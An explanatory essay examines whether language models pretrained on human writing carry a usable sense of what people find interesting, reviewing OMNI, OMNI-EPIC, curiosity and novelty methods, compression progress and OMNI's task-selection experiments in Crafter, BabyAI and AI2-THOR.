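# Whether pretraining on human text gives language models a usable model of human interestingness

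## The claim that language models know what people find interesting

Open-ended learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that keep finding new and worthwhile things to do. Unlike most machine-learning systems, they have no fixed final goal, such as winning a game or labeling a photograph. An open-ended system picks or invents a task, learns it, stores it and moves on to another, so it must repeatedly decide what to try next. Since 2023, several research groups have given that decision to a large language model, on the grounds that a model trained on human writing has already learned what people find interesting.

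*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed that language models' knowledge of what people find interesting could help choose which tasks an agent should learn. An agent is a program that acts in a world and learns from the results. In a kitchen, it could spend forever rearranging the silverware, because each arrangement is a slightly different task that it can learn. A rich world holds infinitely many tasks, most of them either far too hard or pointless, and nobody can write a good syllabus by hand because it would have to follow the agent's skills as they grow.

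An existing measure called learning progress partly solves this problem. It tracks how fast the agent's success rate on a task is changing. Zhang and colleagues compute it from two running averages of the success rate, one that responds quickly and one that responds slowly, and take the gap between them after some reweighting. There is no gap if the agent always fails at the task or mastered it long ago. A wide gap means that the agent is learning the task or forgetting it. Choosing tasks by this gap keeps the agent at the edge of its ability, which is a real improvement over choosing at random. But this method would still keep selecting new silverware arrangements, because the agent starts out clumsy at each one and improves with practice, which widens the gap.

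*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor system that also writes the code for its own simulated worlds. The paper gives a football example of the same problem, kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. Such tasks have the right difficulty but are not interesting, which Zhang and colleagues take to mean worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel. They decline to define interestingness further, and cite Justice Potter Stewart's remark that he knew a thing when he saw it.

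### Why formulas for surprise and novelty went wrong

Instead of asking a language model what is interesting, researchers can define interestingness with a formula, which they have tried to do since at least 1991. Much of that work equates interest with surprise. The agent has a model that predicts what it will see after each action, and its reward is the size of the prediction error. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the reward as −log p(φ(x′) | x, a), where x is what the agent sees now, a is its action, and φ(x′) is an encoded version of what it sees next. The reward is larger when the model gave the outcome a lower probability.

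Training agents on surprise alone works better than one might expect. Burda and colleagues did this without rewarding the agents for their game scores. One version still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games they tried, and another agent reached 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. They attribute this to game designers, who place novelty along the path they want players to take, so that a curious agent follows it too. The agents' success may therefore be due as much to the designers as to the training method.

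One experiment put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The next channel is unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for surprise always gets a reward for changing it. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did reach the goal reliably after a long enough run. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of tree leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent that predicts pixels will stay curious about forever. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures the effect on a 30-by-30 grid in which some cells always show the same picture and others show fresh random noise on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the surprise-seeking agent's average error on the predictable cells was about 7.1, close to the 7.07 that even a perfect model would have on the noisy cells. An agent that wandered at random had an average error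 of about 2.3 on the predictable cells.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the earliest fix, which was to reward prediction errors only when they shrink over time. This is learning progress applied to predictions instead of tasks. It stops the agent from getting stuck on the television, but the agent can still get stuck on things that are learnable but uninteresting, like the silverware.

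Novelty scores fail differently. The system keeps an archive of everything found so far and rewards whatever lies far from its nearest neighbours in the archive. For example, a robot in a walled maze might be scored on how far its stopping place is from every earlier one. To keep scoring, it must learn to get around walls, because the unvisited places lie behind them. But if part of the outer wall is removed, the robot can wander into the empty field outside and stop a little further along each time. Every stop counts as new, so the robot maximises its score while learning almost nothing about mazes.

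Zhang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which Marilyn Strathern worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Inside the walls, distance from old stopping places correlated with skill, but nothing in the score required it to. A search that optimizes only the score will eventually find ways to score well without skill. Zhang and colleagues conclude that specifying by hand what makes a learning challenge interesting is unlikely to work.

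A more careful definition of open-endedness leaves the same gap. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if it is both novel and learnable to an observer who watches it produce a series of artifacts and tries to predict the later ones. The system is novel if, for any fixed t, an observer who has seen only the first t artifacts always has a higher expected error on some later artifact than on the ones before it. It is learnable if seeing more of the series lowers the observer's expected error on the artifacts still to come.

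The definition excludes two kinds of noisy television. A screen of uniform noise is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that switches to an arbitrary new kind of noise at each press of the remote control stays novel but is not learnable, because earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

But the definition has no term for interestingness. Hughes and colleagues say the observer's loss function captures it, by reflecting which features of an artifact the observer thinks are useful to learn about. In their example, a system designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but can't learn from them. An alien with vast aerospace knowledge understands them but finds nothing new. An engineering student finds them both new and learnable. To build a system that keeps interesting people, developers still need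 some way to find out what people care about.

### What the claim says

Zhang and colleagues propose using text to learn what interests people. They claim that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, "already internalize human concepts of interestingness". Language models are the best-known kind. The reason they give is that the training data come from people, and "humans naturally write about what they find interesting or boring".

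"Already" means that nobody has to collect examples of interesting tasks and train a model on them. It is enough to give a language model a prompt that describes the world, lists what the agent can do, and asks which other tasks a person would find interesting to learn next. Zhang and colleagues call a language model used in this way a model of interestingness. In three simulated worlds, agents that used one to choose tasks learned more tasks than agents guided by learning progress alone.

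The claim also credits one stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. Post-training then uses instructions, human ratings or checked answers to turn the model into an assistant or a reasoner. When Zhang and colleagues discuss how to improve their method, they describe the starting model as well versed in human interestingness through pretraining, and treat any further human feedback as refinement. The claim is hard to test because most of the models people query have gone through both stages. A good result might be partly due to the human ratings used in post-training, and a bad one might mean that post-training weakened what the model had learned in pretraining.

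Within a year, papers were using the claim as a premise. Faldor and colleagues say their task generator works because the model "has distilled a sense of what is interesting" from internet data. Hughes and colleagues state the claim in one sentence, citing OMNI, and then argue that foundation models can vary existing artifacts and judge which variations deserve more exploration, and so might drive systems that make discoveries of value to people. OMNI's evidence was far narrower. It came from gathering wood, fetching coloured balls and keys, and handling kitchen objects in simulation.

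*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) notes that nobody had tested this assumption by directly comparing the goals models choose with those people choose. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, makes a similar complaint about automated mathematics, where systems usually rely on a hand-picked measure or a language model to judge how interesting a result is. He argues that neither is known to match what humans value.

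### Stated interest, revealed interest and fruitfulness

The claim is hard to check partly because "what people find interesting" can mean either stated or revealed interest. Stated interest is what people say or write is interesting, including the ratings they give when a researcher asks for them. Revealed interest is what people explore when they are free to choose. *Picbreeder*, a website for evolving pictures, provides an especially direct record of revealed interest. Visitors pick the images that appeal to them, without having to give a reason, and the software breeds a new generation from those images. Anyone can also continue from an image that somebody else has published.

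A direction is fruitful if pursuing it later leads to good results or further discoveries. Researchers in open-ended learning care a great deal about fruitfulness because much of what they want from an explorer is stepping stones, finds that are valuable mainly because they can lead to something better. OMNI-EPIC keeps its archive partly to supply stepping stones, and gives the language model earlier tasks as material for harder ones.

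A story from Bell Laboratories shows how easily the problems scientists consider important can differ from the ones they work on. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. He recalled eating lunch with the chemists and asking them what the important problems in their field were, then, later, which of those they were working on. Finally he asked why they were doing their work if it was not important and not likely to lead to anything important. He was not welcome at the table after that. Some months later, one of the chemists told him that thinking about the question all summer had been worthwhile, but that it had not changed the chemist's research.

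The chemist called one problem important but worked on another. Suppose neither problem came to much, and the lasting product was a measuring technique the chemist had devised along the way and thought dull. A model that had learned to predict the lunchtime answers would have missed both the choice of research and the technique.

The last kind of gap has been measured in mathematics. Gangloff recorded which theorems in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs, contributors had marked as main results, which appeared on curated lists, and which had names. He then tested how well later use, meaning how much other proofs in the library draw on a theorem, picks out the same theorems. When a theorem that mathematicians singled out is compared with one from the same subfield that they did not, later use ranks the singled-out theorem higher between 58% and 63% of the time, depending on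 the label, compared with 50% by chance. Similarly, ranking the results within a research paper by whether they are stated in the introduction and by their type, such as theorem or lemma, places a result that later papers cite above an uncited one about 62% of the time.

The labels behind these figures fall somewhere between stated and revealed interest. Gangloff calls them revealed preferences because they record decisions mathematicians actually made, but marking a finished theorem as a main result is different from choosing to work on it. Heavy use is also an imperfect measure of fruitfulness, because a minor lemma can appear in hundreds of proofs without opening any new direction. Definitions also behave differently from theorems. Later use was the best predictor he found of which definitions the contributors had marked as main ones, and a definition's form did not predict how much it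 would be used. The gap between esteem and usefulness therefore seems to depend on the kind of item being judged.

OMNI's claim rests on what people write, so it applies most directly to what people say they find interesting. But an explorer meant to keep discovering things needs to find what will lead to further discoveries.

### What "usable" could mean

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. The least demanding use is filtering out trivial repeats. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model proposes a task, and the system fetches the most similar tasks from the archive and uses a second query to check whether the new one is interestingly different from them. If it is not, the system discards it and requests another. This filtering requires a model to recognize near-duplicates but not to have good taste, and a mistake wastes one training run or loses one task.

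Standing in for human raters is harder. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares language models' judgments of how interesting mathematics problems are with people's judgments. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) makes a similar comparison for photographs using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, partly in the hope of reducing labelling by hand. A model that replaces raters must predict degrees of interest for a particular group of people, since raters disagree. A reasonable ceiling on its agreement with people is the split-half baseline, which measures how well one half of the human raters agrees with the other half. However, these comparisons concern only stated interest, and a model could match the raters perfectly without being any guide to what is worth pursuing.

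The most ambitious use is to let a model steer a long exploration or a programme of research, where each choice determines which further choices become available. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) notes that open-ended exploration is already the stated goal of systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve. It argues that current agents explore stochastically, not curiously. They draw varied samples from a model, but the function that turns a context into the next word stays the same, whatever the agent has found.

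Goodhart's law applies here too. A model of interestingness is under little optimisation pressure when it only filters tasks one at a time, but a system that spends months producing whatever the model rates as interesting is optimising against it, much as the robot outside the maze optimised against its novelty score. Zhang and colleagues write that if a task generator were trained to score well with the model, the model might eventually stop being a good indicator of what is interesting. They suggest collecting new human judgments as often as necessary.

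## Why text might or might not carry a sense of what is worth exploring

Zhang and colleagues argue for their claim in only a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People write more about what interests them, so the amount of text on a subject is a rough sign of how many people have cared about it.
2. They also write their judgments down. Critics review films, readers recommend books, and scientists open papers by explaining why a problem deserves attention.
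3. A model that predicts such text does better if it can anticipate the judgments. Once a critic has described the plot, a model that has picked up what critics like has a better chance of predicting the verdict.
4. A prompt can then call the judgments up. Someone who asks the model which of ten tasks a person would find interesting is asking it to continue a text in which a person makes that choice.

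Writing takes time that the writer could have spent on something else, so how much people write about a topic is evidence of how much it interests them. The evidence is noisy because people also write a great deal about things they have to deal with, such as tax returns, whether or not they find them interesting.

A model may predict text well without having learned the judgments behind it. If a film review opens with a complaint about the seats, the verdict is usually negative, and a model can predict the rest from the tone without knowing what makes a film good. A newly invented robot task comes with no such hints. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, an essay on machine creativity, Budd and Scarfe (2026) grant that AI systems can often recognise good solutions that they could not produce, but they think this recognition can rely on fairly shallow pattern matching. Such matching may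 be enough to filter out near-copies of old tasks but not to judge an unfamiliar kind of task.

### The comparison with common sense

The argument is plausible because language models have learned common sense from text. They have learned that a dropped glass will probably break, for example, although hardly anyone writes this down as a rule. Hughes and colleagues discuss common sense alongside a sense of what is worth exploring. They introduce OMNI's claim by remarking that people who make discoveries draw on common sense and on what they know of the world and their field.

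Interest may be harder to learn from text than common sense, because people's reports of it can't be checked against a shared world. Thousands of people who write about dropped glasses are describing the same physics, so their accounts mostly agree, and anyone who doubts a model's prediction can drop a glass. Herrmann and Schmidhuber, in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat interestingness as a relation between an object's structure and the learner's current state. The proof that there are infinitely many primes may thrill a twelve-year-old and bore a number theorist. Both can write about it sincerely, and no amount of further text will settle which of them is right.

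A reader can also both gain and lose the knowledge needed to follow a text. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. The reader learns something new from each, and earlier articles help with later ones, until the reader's memory is full and they start forgetting. Someone who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, a method for calculating derivatives, even though the article has not changed.

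The comparison can still hold if the model learns how interest depends on knowledge. People who have just learned to juggle three balls tend to want to try four, and textbooks, tutorials and hobby forums contain many such sequences. This pattern might be fairly stable even though no single task is interesting to everyone. The prompt would then have to describe what the learner already knows, which is why OMNI's prompts list the agent's skills. Researchers could check the model by watching what people with those skills choose next, though the choices would vary, unlike the result of dropping a glass.

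### What people never write, and what they write too late

Hughes and colleagues also argue that no fixed dataset is likely to teach a model to be open-ended, because the process by which ideas develop and inventions arise is "seldom recorded neatly and comprehensively". In the same paper, they credit models with human notions of interestingness. The two positions are compatible. A model might know which finished ideas and inventions people admire without knowing how anyone got from one to the next, which is what an explorer has to work out.

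Much of what holds people's attention never gets written down. A chemist who spends a week on an odd smell and traces it to a dirty flask will probably write nothing about it. People could not write some of it down even if they tried. Budd and Scarfe describe taste as a sense of what works, even when the person who has it cannot say why.

Text may convey what people find interesting even if they rarely explain it, since people rarely spell out common sense either and models still learned a good deal of it. A model can learn that glasses break, even if nobody says so, when enough people mention sweeping up the pieces. Interest also leaves indirect traces, such as a question posted to a forum at two in the morning or a long digression in a letter. Text provides much less evidence about choices people make without writing anything, such as which images they click on Picbreeder.

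Timing is a separate problem, because people write much of their praise after something has succeeded. Lila Sciences, in *What's a Science Startup Doing With an Open-Endedness Team?*, describes a researcher named Sheppard who kept analysing some strange diamond crystals despite their apparently low quality. They turned out to be a stepping stone to further advances, and the team had thrown out as junk the samples it needed. The company published the story because the crystals proved useful. Most people who keep a batch of bad crystals presumably get nothing useful from them, and nobody writes about it. A model that learns from such stories may learn to recognise what is interesting only after the text has reported its success, which an explorer can't know when choosing what to pursue.

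Herrmann and Schmidhuber make a similar complaint about mathematical measures of interest. Most of these measure how much a learner gained after it has done the work, but an explorer must decide where to spend effort before doing it. The same complaint applies to text.

People often write about ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out. Researchers write grant proposals and referee reports, and people argue online about which new gadget will matter. Training data can include both these early opinions and later accounts of what happened, so a model could in principle learn which kinds of early enthusiasm tend to prove justified, provided that people's foresight is good enough to learn from.

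Grant proposals may be a poor source of judgments about what is worth exploring. Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist and one of OMNI's four authors, told the podcast host Jim O'Shaughnessy, in *The Trap of the Objective*, that funders want to know the results and impact in advance. He said he could not offer them his most interesting ideas because he did not know where they would lead. If many scientists do the same, proposals leave out the judgments that an explorer would most like to copy.

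Hindsight is less of a problem if the model only has to match the interests people state, because someone who came to admire the vacuum tube after the invention of the computer still admires it. It is more of a problem for judging fruitfulness, because the model needs to recognise a good direction before anyone has followed it.

### A fixed model and a growing archive

Whether a task is new depends on what the system has already done, and a language model whose training ended last year was not trained on any of it. Hughes and colleagues write that to stay novel to an observer, a system must keep adapting to the artifacts already produced and to the observer's changing beliefs. In Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, raised a related objection to OMNI-EPIC and a sister system. He liked the work but did not consider the systems truly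 open-ended. He thinks they are less inventive because they use language models that learned from human data and no longer change.

*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) describes a system that changes its standard of novelty as it designs spaceships. The system alternates between two phases. In the first, it searches for spaceships as different as possible from those it has found. In the second, it trains a neural network to compress the new spaceships into short descriptions. The distance between these descriptions then becomes the measure of difference for the next search.

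A language model can partly account for what has already been explored without retraining, because developers can put the archive in the prompt. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model's ability to respond to context undermines, at least in principle, the argument that it cannot be open-ended. OMNI-EPIC already uses its archive this way, fetching similar tasks for comparison. According to Science News, it had generated more than 200 tasks when the team stopped it because of computing costs. An archive of that size is easy to search.

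Judging whether a task is new will be harder with larger archives. If the system shows the model only the tasks that look most similar, the model may miss an old task that is worded differently but teaches the same thing. A list of completed tasks also gives limited information about what an agent has learned. For example, two agents can both have opened a door when one had learned to use the handle and the other fell against the door in the right place.

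### Whose taste, and how much pressure it can bear

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Science News that language models are "super normie", since they more or less average everything on the internet. An average can suit nobody, as when half of a puzzle club loves very hard puzzles, the other half loves easy ones, and a medium puzzle disappoints every member. *Artificial Fun* (2016), a paper on what different kinds of mind might enjoy, notes that the same novelty can be fun for one person and boring for another.

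In pretraining, a model learns which words tend to follow which context, which is different from averaging people. Text by someone who loves very hard puzzles continues differently from text by a beginner, so describing the reader in the prompt should change the answer. Averaging mostly enters when a system prompts the model for what "a human" would find interesting and takes the most likely reply. Developers could instead prompt it for what each of many different people would find interesting, although simulated people may differ less than real ones, especially if post-training has narrowed the range of the model's answers.

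Togelius also said that mediocrity may be an asset in some of these systems, by producing something "novel but not too novel". This seems right for a robot that has just learned to kick a ball, which needs a modest next step. It is less reassuring in research, where many people have probably already had the moderately novel ideas and some of them will have tried them.

Heavy use of the model's judgments also creates a risk of Goodhart's law. Hughes and colleagues suggest thinking of the model as a proxy observer that guides the system on behalf of the people outside it. They worry that a system working in a very broad field could end up pursuing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

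*A Matter of Interest* provides a small piece of evidence on how well such a proxy works on machine-made material. Some of its mathematics problems were written by humans and some by language models. How closely a model agreed with people on the human-written problems was not significantly related to how closely it agreed with them on the machine-written ones. So a developer who picks a judge by testing it on human material may not get the best judge of what the system produces.

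The result concerns how models rank against one another, and does not show that agreement collapses under optimisation. A comparison across a limited number of models can also miss a weak relationship. Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting fresh human ratings of the system's own output. These would show if the judge was failing, but would bring back some of the hand labelling that the language model was supposed to replace.

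### Why follow interest at all?

OMNI's focus on human interest draws on an argument that Stanley and Joel Lehman, two of its four authors, made in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that an ambitious goal is often a bad guide to reaching it, because the way there leads through stepping stones. *Review Essay*, an online review of the book, compares the search to a frog crossing a foggy lake. Each lily pad brings some pads within reach and puts others out of reach, and the frog cannot see which ones lead to the far side.

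Stanley and Lehman's central point is that the steps toward a goal usually do not resemble it, so heading for whatever looks most like the goal is unreliable. Stanley's favourite example is the vacuum tube, which engineers used to build the first computers, although the people who developed it were not thinking about computers. He says that if someone had gathered brilliant scientists in about 1850 and told them to drop the boring tubes and build a computer, the world would have ended up with neither. Stanley calls this deception, because the step that leads to the goal looks wrong when judged against it. On Picbreeder too, the images that led to a good picture rarely resembled it, according to the University of Central Florida (2015), where Stanley then worked.

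A person who ignores the goal still needs some way to choose. Stanley suggests choosing what seems interesting, which he insists is the opposite of choosing at random. People know a great deal about their own past and very little about the distant future. Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that when he calls something interesting, "I'm using my entire life experience". On this view, a hunch about what is interesting may draw on more information than a plan does.

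*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) turned the idea into a method for evolving robot controllers in deceptive mazes, where heading straight for the exit leads into dead ends. A computer searches for behaviours unlike those it has seen, a person picks the most promising ones, and the search continues from there. Neither the person nor the computer follows an explicit goal. The paper assumes that people can spot promising stepping stones, and it says that objectives are sometimes useful.

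The argument against goals is stronger than the argument for interest. Examples like the vacuum tube show that important steps can look irrelevant beforehand, but not how often interesting steps turn out to be important, because nobody has counted the interesting things that led nowhere. Stanley says Wikipedia's list of serendipitous discoveries consistently features people with good track records, and he takes this as a sign that some people are better than others at noticing opportunities. This evidence is suggestive, but the list contains only successes, and people with good track records also get more laboratories, assistants and attention from biographers.

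Even if human interest is a good guide to what is worth exploring, a model's copy of it may not be. Stanley attributes the success of human interest to its drawing on everything a person has lived through, including much that nobody wrote down. Budd and Scarfe add that creativity does best when many independent people each follow their own interests, because each can find things that only their own path leads to. A thousand copies of one model, given the same prompt, will tend to try similar things, unlike a thousand people with different histories. Budd and Scarfe also stress the ability to respond to accidents. In their example, the engineer Percy Spencer noticed a chocolate bar melting in his pocket beside a magnetron, a radar component, understood what this meant, and went on to invent the microwave oven.

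On the other hand, a language model is trained on far more text than any person could read. If good hunches come from broad knowledge, it may have some that no person has. Stanley and Lehman also can't consistently claim that only human experience can provide a sense of what is worth exploring, because part of their evidence is novelty search, the archive-based method that guided the robot through the maze. Novelty search relies on a formula, not life experience, and Stanley says it often finds better solutions than a search aimed at the goal.

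The stepping-stone argument therefore allows for an artificial guide but does not show that a language model can be one. The model would have to choose the odd crystals or the vacuum tube while they still looked unpromising. It could explain perfectly why vacuum tubes were important and still fail to do this. The wording of the prompt also matters, because asking which task is interesting as a step towards some distant goal brings back the goal that Stanley and Lehman wanted to remove.

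### Measuring interest by the learner's own progress

Schmidhuber has long defended an account of interestingness that does not depend on human taste. On his theory, a learner finds something interesting when it helps the learner compress its experience better, which usually means that the learner has found a pattern. According to the DeLeNoX paper's summary, an agent gets bored with things it already compresses as well as it can and with things it cannot compress at all. It is interested in things between these extremes, which it can still learn to compress better.

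Herrmann and Schmidhuber define compression progress in words, as the fall in the total number of bits needed to describe the learner's model and then the data with the help of that model. In symbols:

progress = [L(M) + L(D | M)] − [L(M′) + L(D | M′)]

Here D is all the learner's data, including the new object. M is the learner's model before it learns from the object, and M′ is its model afterwards. L(M) is the length of the model in bits, and L(D | M) is the number of bits needed to encode the data given the model. The model's length is counted so that the learner can't score well just by memorising everything.

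Leaving aside the rest of the data, suppose the new object is a string of 1,000 bits made of a 20-bit block repeated 50 times. Until a learner notices the repetition, it must store all 1,000 bits. After that, it can store the block in 20 bits and an instruction to repeat it in perhaps 40 more.

| String | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
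| Repeating block, not yet noticed | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
| Repeating block, already known | 60 | 60 | 0 |

This solves the noisy television problem, because random digits can't be compressed. It also makes interest depend on the learner, since the same repeating string can be worth 940 bits to one learner and none to another.

A learner knows its progress only after it has learned, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress predicts future progress. Suppose a learner tries larger and larger models of an object. Let t be the size in bits that it has reached, and m̂ the size of the model that last brought a saving. If chance alone produced the object, the probability that a larger model will bring another saving falls roughly as 2^−(t−m̂). This factor is 1/8 three bits after the last saving and 1/1,024 after ten. These figures show how fast the probability falls, not the probability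 itself, because the full result includes a correction that depends on the object's length. In practice, the result favors staying with whatever has yielded an insight recently.

The probability of another saving depends on the kind of world the learner lives in. If short programs produce the objects, another saving becomes more likely by a factor of about k̂ − t − 1, where k̂ is the length of the best description so far. With k̂ at 100 bits and t at 50, the factor is about 49. If the world strongly favours programs that run quickly, the probability is close to zero, because the learner would already have found the saving.

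The proofs concern running times too long for any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran about 2.5 billion small programs across three very simple computing systems. In all three, recent progress was associated with more future progress, and the expected remaining progress shrank as the number of steps without progress grew. This supports the idea, but only for the outputs of tiny programs, which are very different from a robot's tasks or a scientist's problems.

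Herrmann and Schmidhuber also object directly to OMNI, though they grant that it can steer through an enormous space of tasks and avoid repetitive ones. They argue that it selects tasks a human would want to learn next, while a machine with a different architecture and different knowledge may learn most from other tasks. A robot might gain a great deal from practicing thousands of slightly different grips on a spoon, which would bore any person. They add that current language models have no special information about what they themselves could still learn, so their choices rest on "an external social heuristic".

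The objection is strongest if the aim is a machine that learns as much as possible. If the aim is discoveries that people value, compression progress has the opposite weakness, because it rewards any pattern the learner can find, however trivial. It is also difficult to measure. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that measuring the progress from a single task may require a full round of training, that the result changes as the learner improves, and that it is hard to tell which examples caused an improvement. The judgments in human writing are easier to obtain, although they reflect what interests people rather than what would interest the machine.

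OMNI used learning progress to find tasks of suitable difficulty and a language model to choose among them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory allows for a similar combination. They concede that a mature learner should consider what an object is about as well as its own recent progress, because long study of a mathematical proof is likely to be worthwhile, unlike long study of a string full of noise. In their terms, this means choosing better assumptions about the world. Human writing contains many opinions about which subjects are worth studying, and a language model could supply them as starting assumptions for the learner to correct.

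## Experiments where a language model picks an agent's next task

If a language model can identify which tasks are worth learning next, an agent that practices the tasks it picks should learn more skills than an agent that gets the same amount of practice without the model. Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI this way, and later experiments have let language models make more of the decisions.

### How OMNI picks a task

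OMNI gives every task a probability of being chosen next. At regular intervals, it tests the agent on all the tasks and updates the probabilities.

The update starts with the agent's success rates, corrected for luck. Suppose an agent that presses buttons at random completes a task 25% of the time and the trained agent completes it 40% of the time. OMNI counts this as (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%. It then updates the two running averages behind the learning-progress score. The fast average moves a tenth of the way towards the newest result, and the slow average moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one. Before taking the gap between them, OMNI passes each average through the function

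f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

which stretches the differences between low success rates and shrinks the differences between high ones. If the slow average is 10% and the fast one 20%, the score is about 0.19. If they are 80% and 90%, it is only about 0.015. Tasks that the agent is just starting to manage therefore get much more practice than tasks it is polishing. Another formula turns the scores into probabilities, with most of the weight on the highest scores.

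OMNI then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones. It starts with the task the agent does best and counts it as interesting without asking the language model. It then prompts the model to pick out which other tasks are interesting, given that the agent can already do this one well. Any task the model rejects counts as boring. OMNI repeats these steps with the agent's best remaining task until it has sorted everything. For example, if the agent is best at collecting wood, the model should reject collecting two or ten pieces of wood, and the next interesting task might be placing a table. The model mostly has to decide which tasks are too similar to those already chosen, and it never has to decide whether collecting wood is worth doing.

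For Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the model was GPT-3. Its prompt describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible and includes three worked examples. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the example answers are "False" for collecting one, two or three pieces of wood and "True" for collecting drinks, making stone swords and placing furnaces in the same quantities. The other two follow the same pattern.

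Finally, OMNI multiplies the probability of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose three tasks have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the model labels the last one boring. Its weight falls to 0.0005, so the total is 0.5005. Dividing by this total gives about 0.40, 0.60 and 0.001. The agent now practises the last task in about one of every thousand attempts instead of half of them.

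### What the agents learned

In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues labelled the 15 tasks unrelated to survival as interesting. Many of these build on one another, since an agent needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to collect stone. The researchers added 90 boring tasks that repeat the interesting ones in larger quantities, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that stand for things far beyond the agent's ability, and scored every attempt at these as a failure.

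Each method had ten runs. In Crafter and in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms and coloured objects, each agent practised for 100 million time steps and counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time. In AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen, the runs were shorter and the threshold was 60%. The table gives the number of tasks learned in the median run.

| World | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
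|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, choosing tasks by learning progress accounts for most of the improvement over random choice, because it steers the agent away from the impossible tasks. With the language model added, the agent learns 27 more tasks and comes close to learning all 15 interesting ones.

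OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46, although they rarely practised them. An agent that is good at collecting wood can collect several pieces without special training. So the researchers were right that these tasks were redundant, at least for this agent.

OMNI also did better than learning progress alone in BabyAI, but the difference was small. BabyAI has 1,364 tasks, each a chain of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. Averaged across all the tasks, OMNI's agents succeeded 0.75% of the time, compared with 0.59% for learning progress alone.

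The kitchen has no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 invents them and writes the code that checks whether the agent has done them, without any worked examples in the prompt. The gap between 13 tasks and 2 is hard to credit to a sense of what is interesting, because the methods also differed in how hard their tasks were. The other two methods drew on random combinations of up to ten steps, most of which were too hard. One combination required the agent to crack an egg, leave a potato in the sink and cut up some bread. GPT-4 was prompted to suggest tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, and its suggestions included picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine. The researchers tested agents only on tasks that had already come up in training, so agents trained on easier tasks probably faced an easier test too.

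### The near-tie with a hand-made list

To check the model's judgments, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with their own sorting of the tasks, which they call an oracle. In Crafter, the oracle gives full weight to the 15 interesting tasks and multiplies the weight of all other tasks by 0.001. In BabyAI, it favours tasks with a single instruction. Agents guided by the language model did about as well as those guided by the oracle, and only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference. Ten runs could have missed a small difference but would probably have revealed a large one.

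The near-tie means the model sorted tasks about as usefully as the researchers did. But the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, and the worked examples in the Crafter prompt illustrate the rule for identifying them. A model that followed this pattern would identify the boring tasks correctly, whatever it had learned about human interests. Zhang and colleagues collected no ratings from other people, so the experiment can't show whether people would agree with the sorting.

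Agents guided by a much simpler filter did about as well as OMNI's on the repeats, with no significant difference over 30 million steps. Zhang and colleagues used a program that turns each task description into a list of numbers, with similar sentences getting similar numbers, and grouped the tasks accordingly. Once one task in a group counted as interesting, the rest counted as boring. This filter also depends on a model trained on text, but that model isn't prompted to judge what people find interesting. Recognising that "collect 3 wood" resembles "collect wood" seems to be enough to produce OMNI's best-known result.

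Zhang and colleagues added compound tasks, which combined two interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, and counted these as boring too. OMNI's agents learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. With the compound tasks included, the sentence filter did significantly worse than OMNI. After "collect wood", the filter can rate "collect wood and stone" as newer than "collect coal" because the longer sentence differs more in wording. The language model was better at identifying that an agent that could already do both halves would gain little from combining them. This is stronger evidence than the main experiment because the model had to account for what the agent would learn, although it was still identifying redundant tasks.

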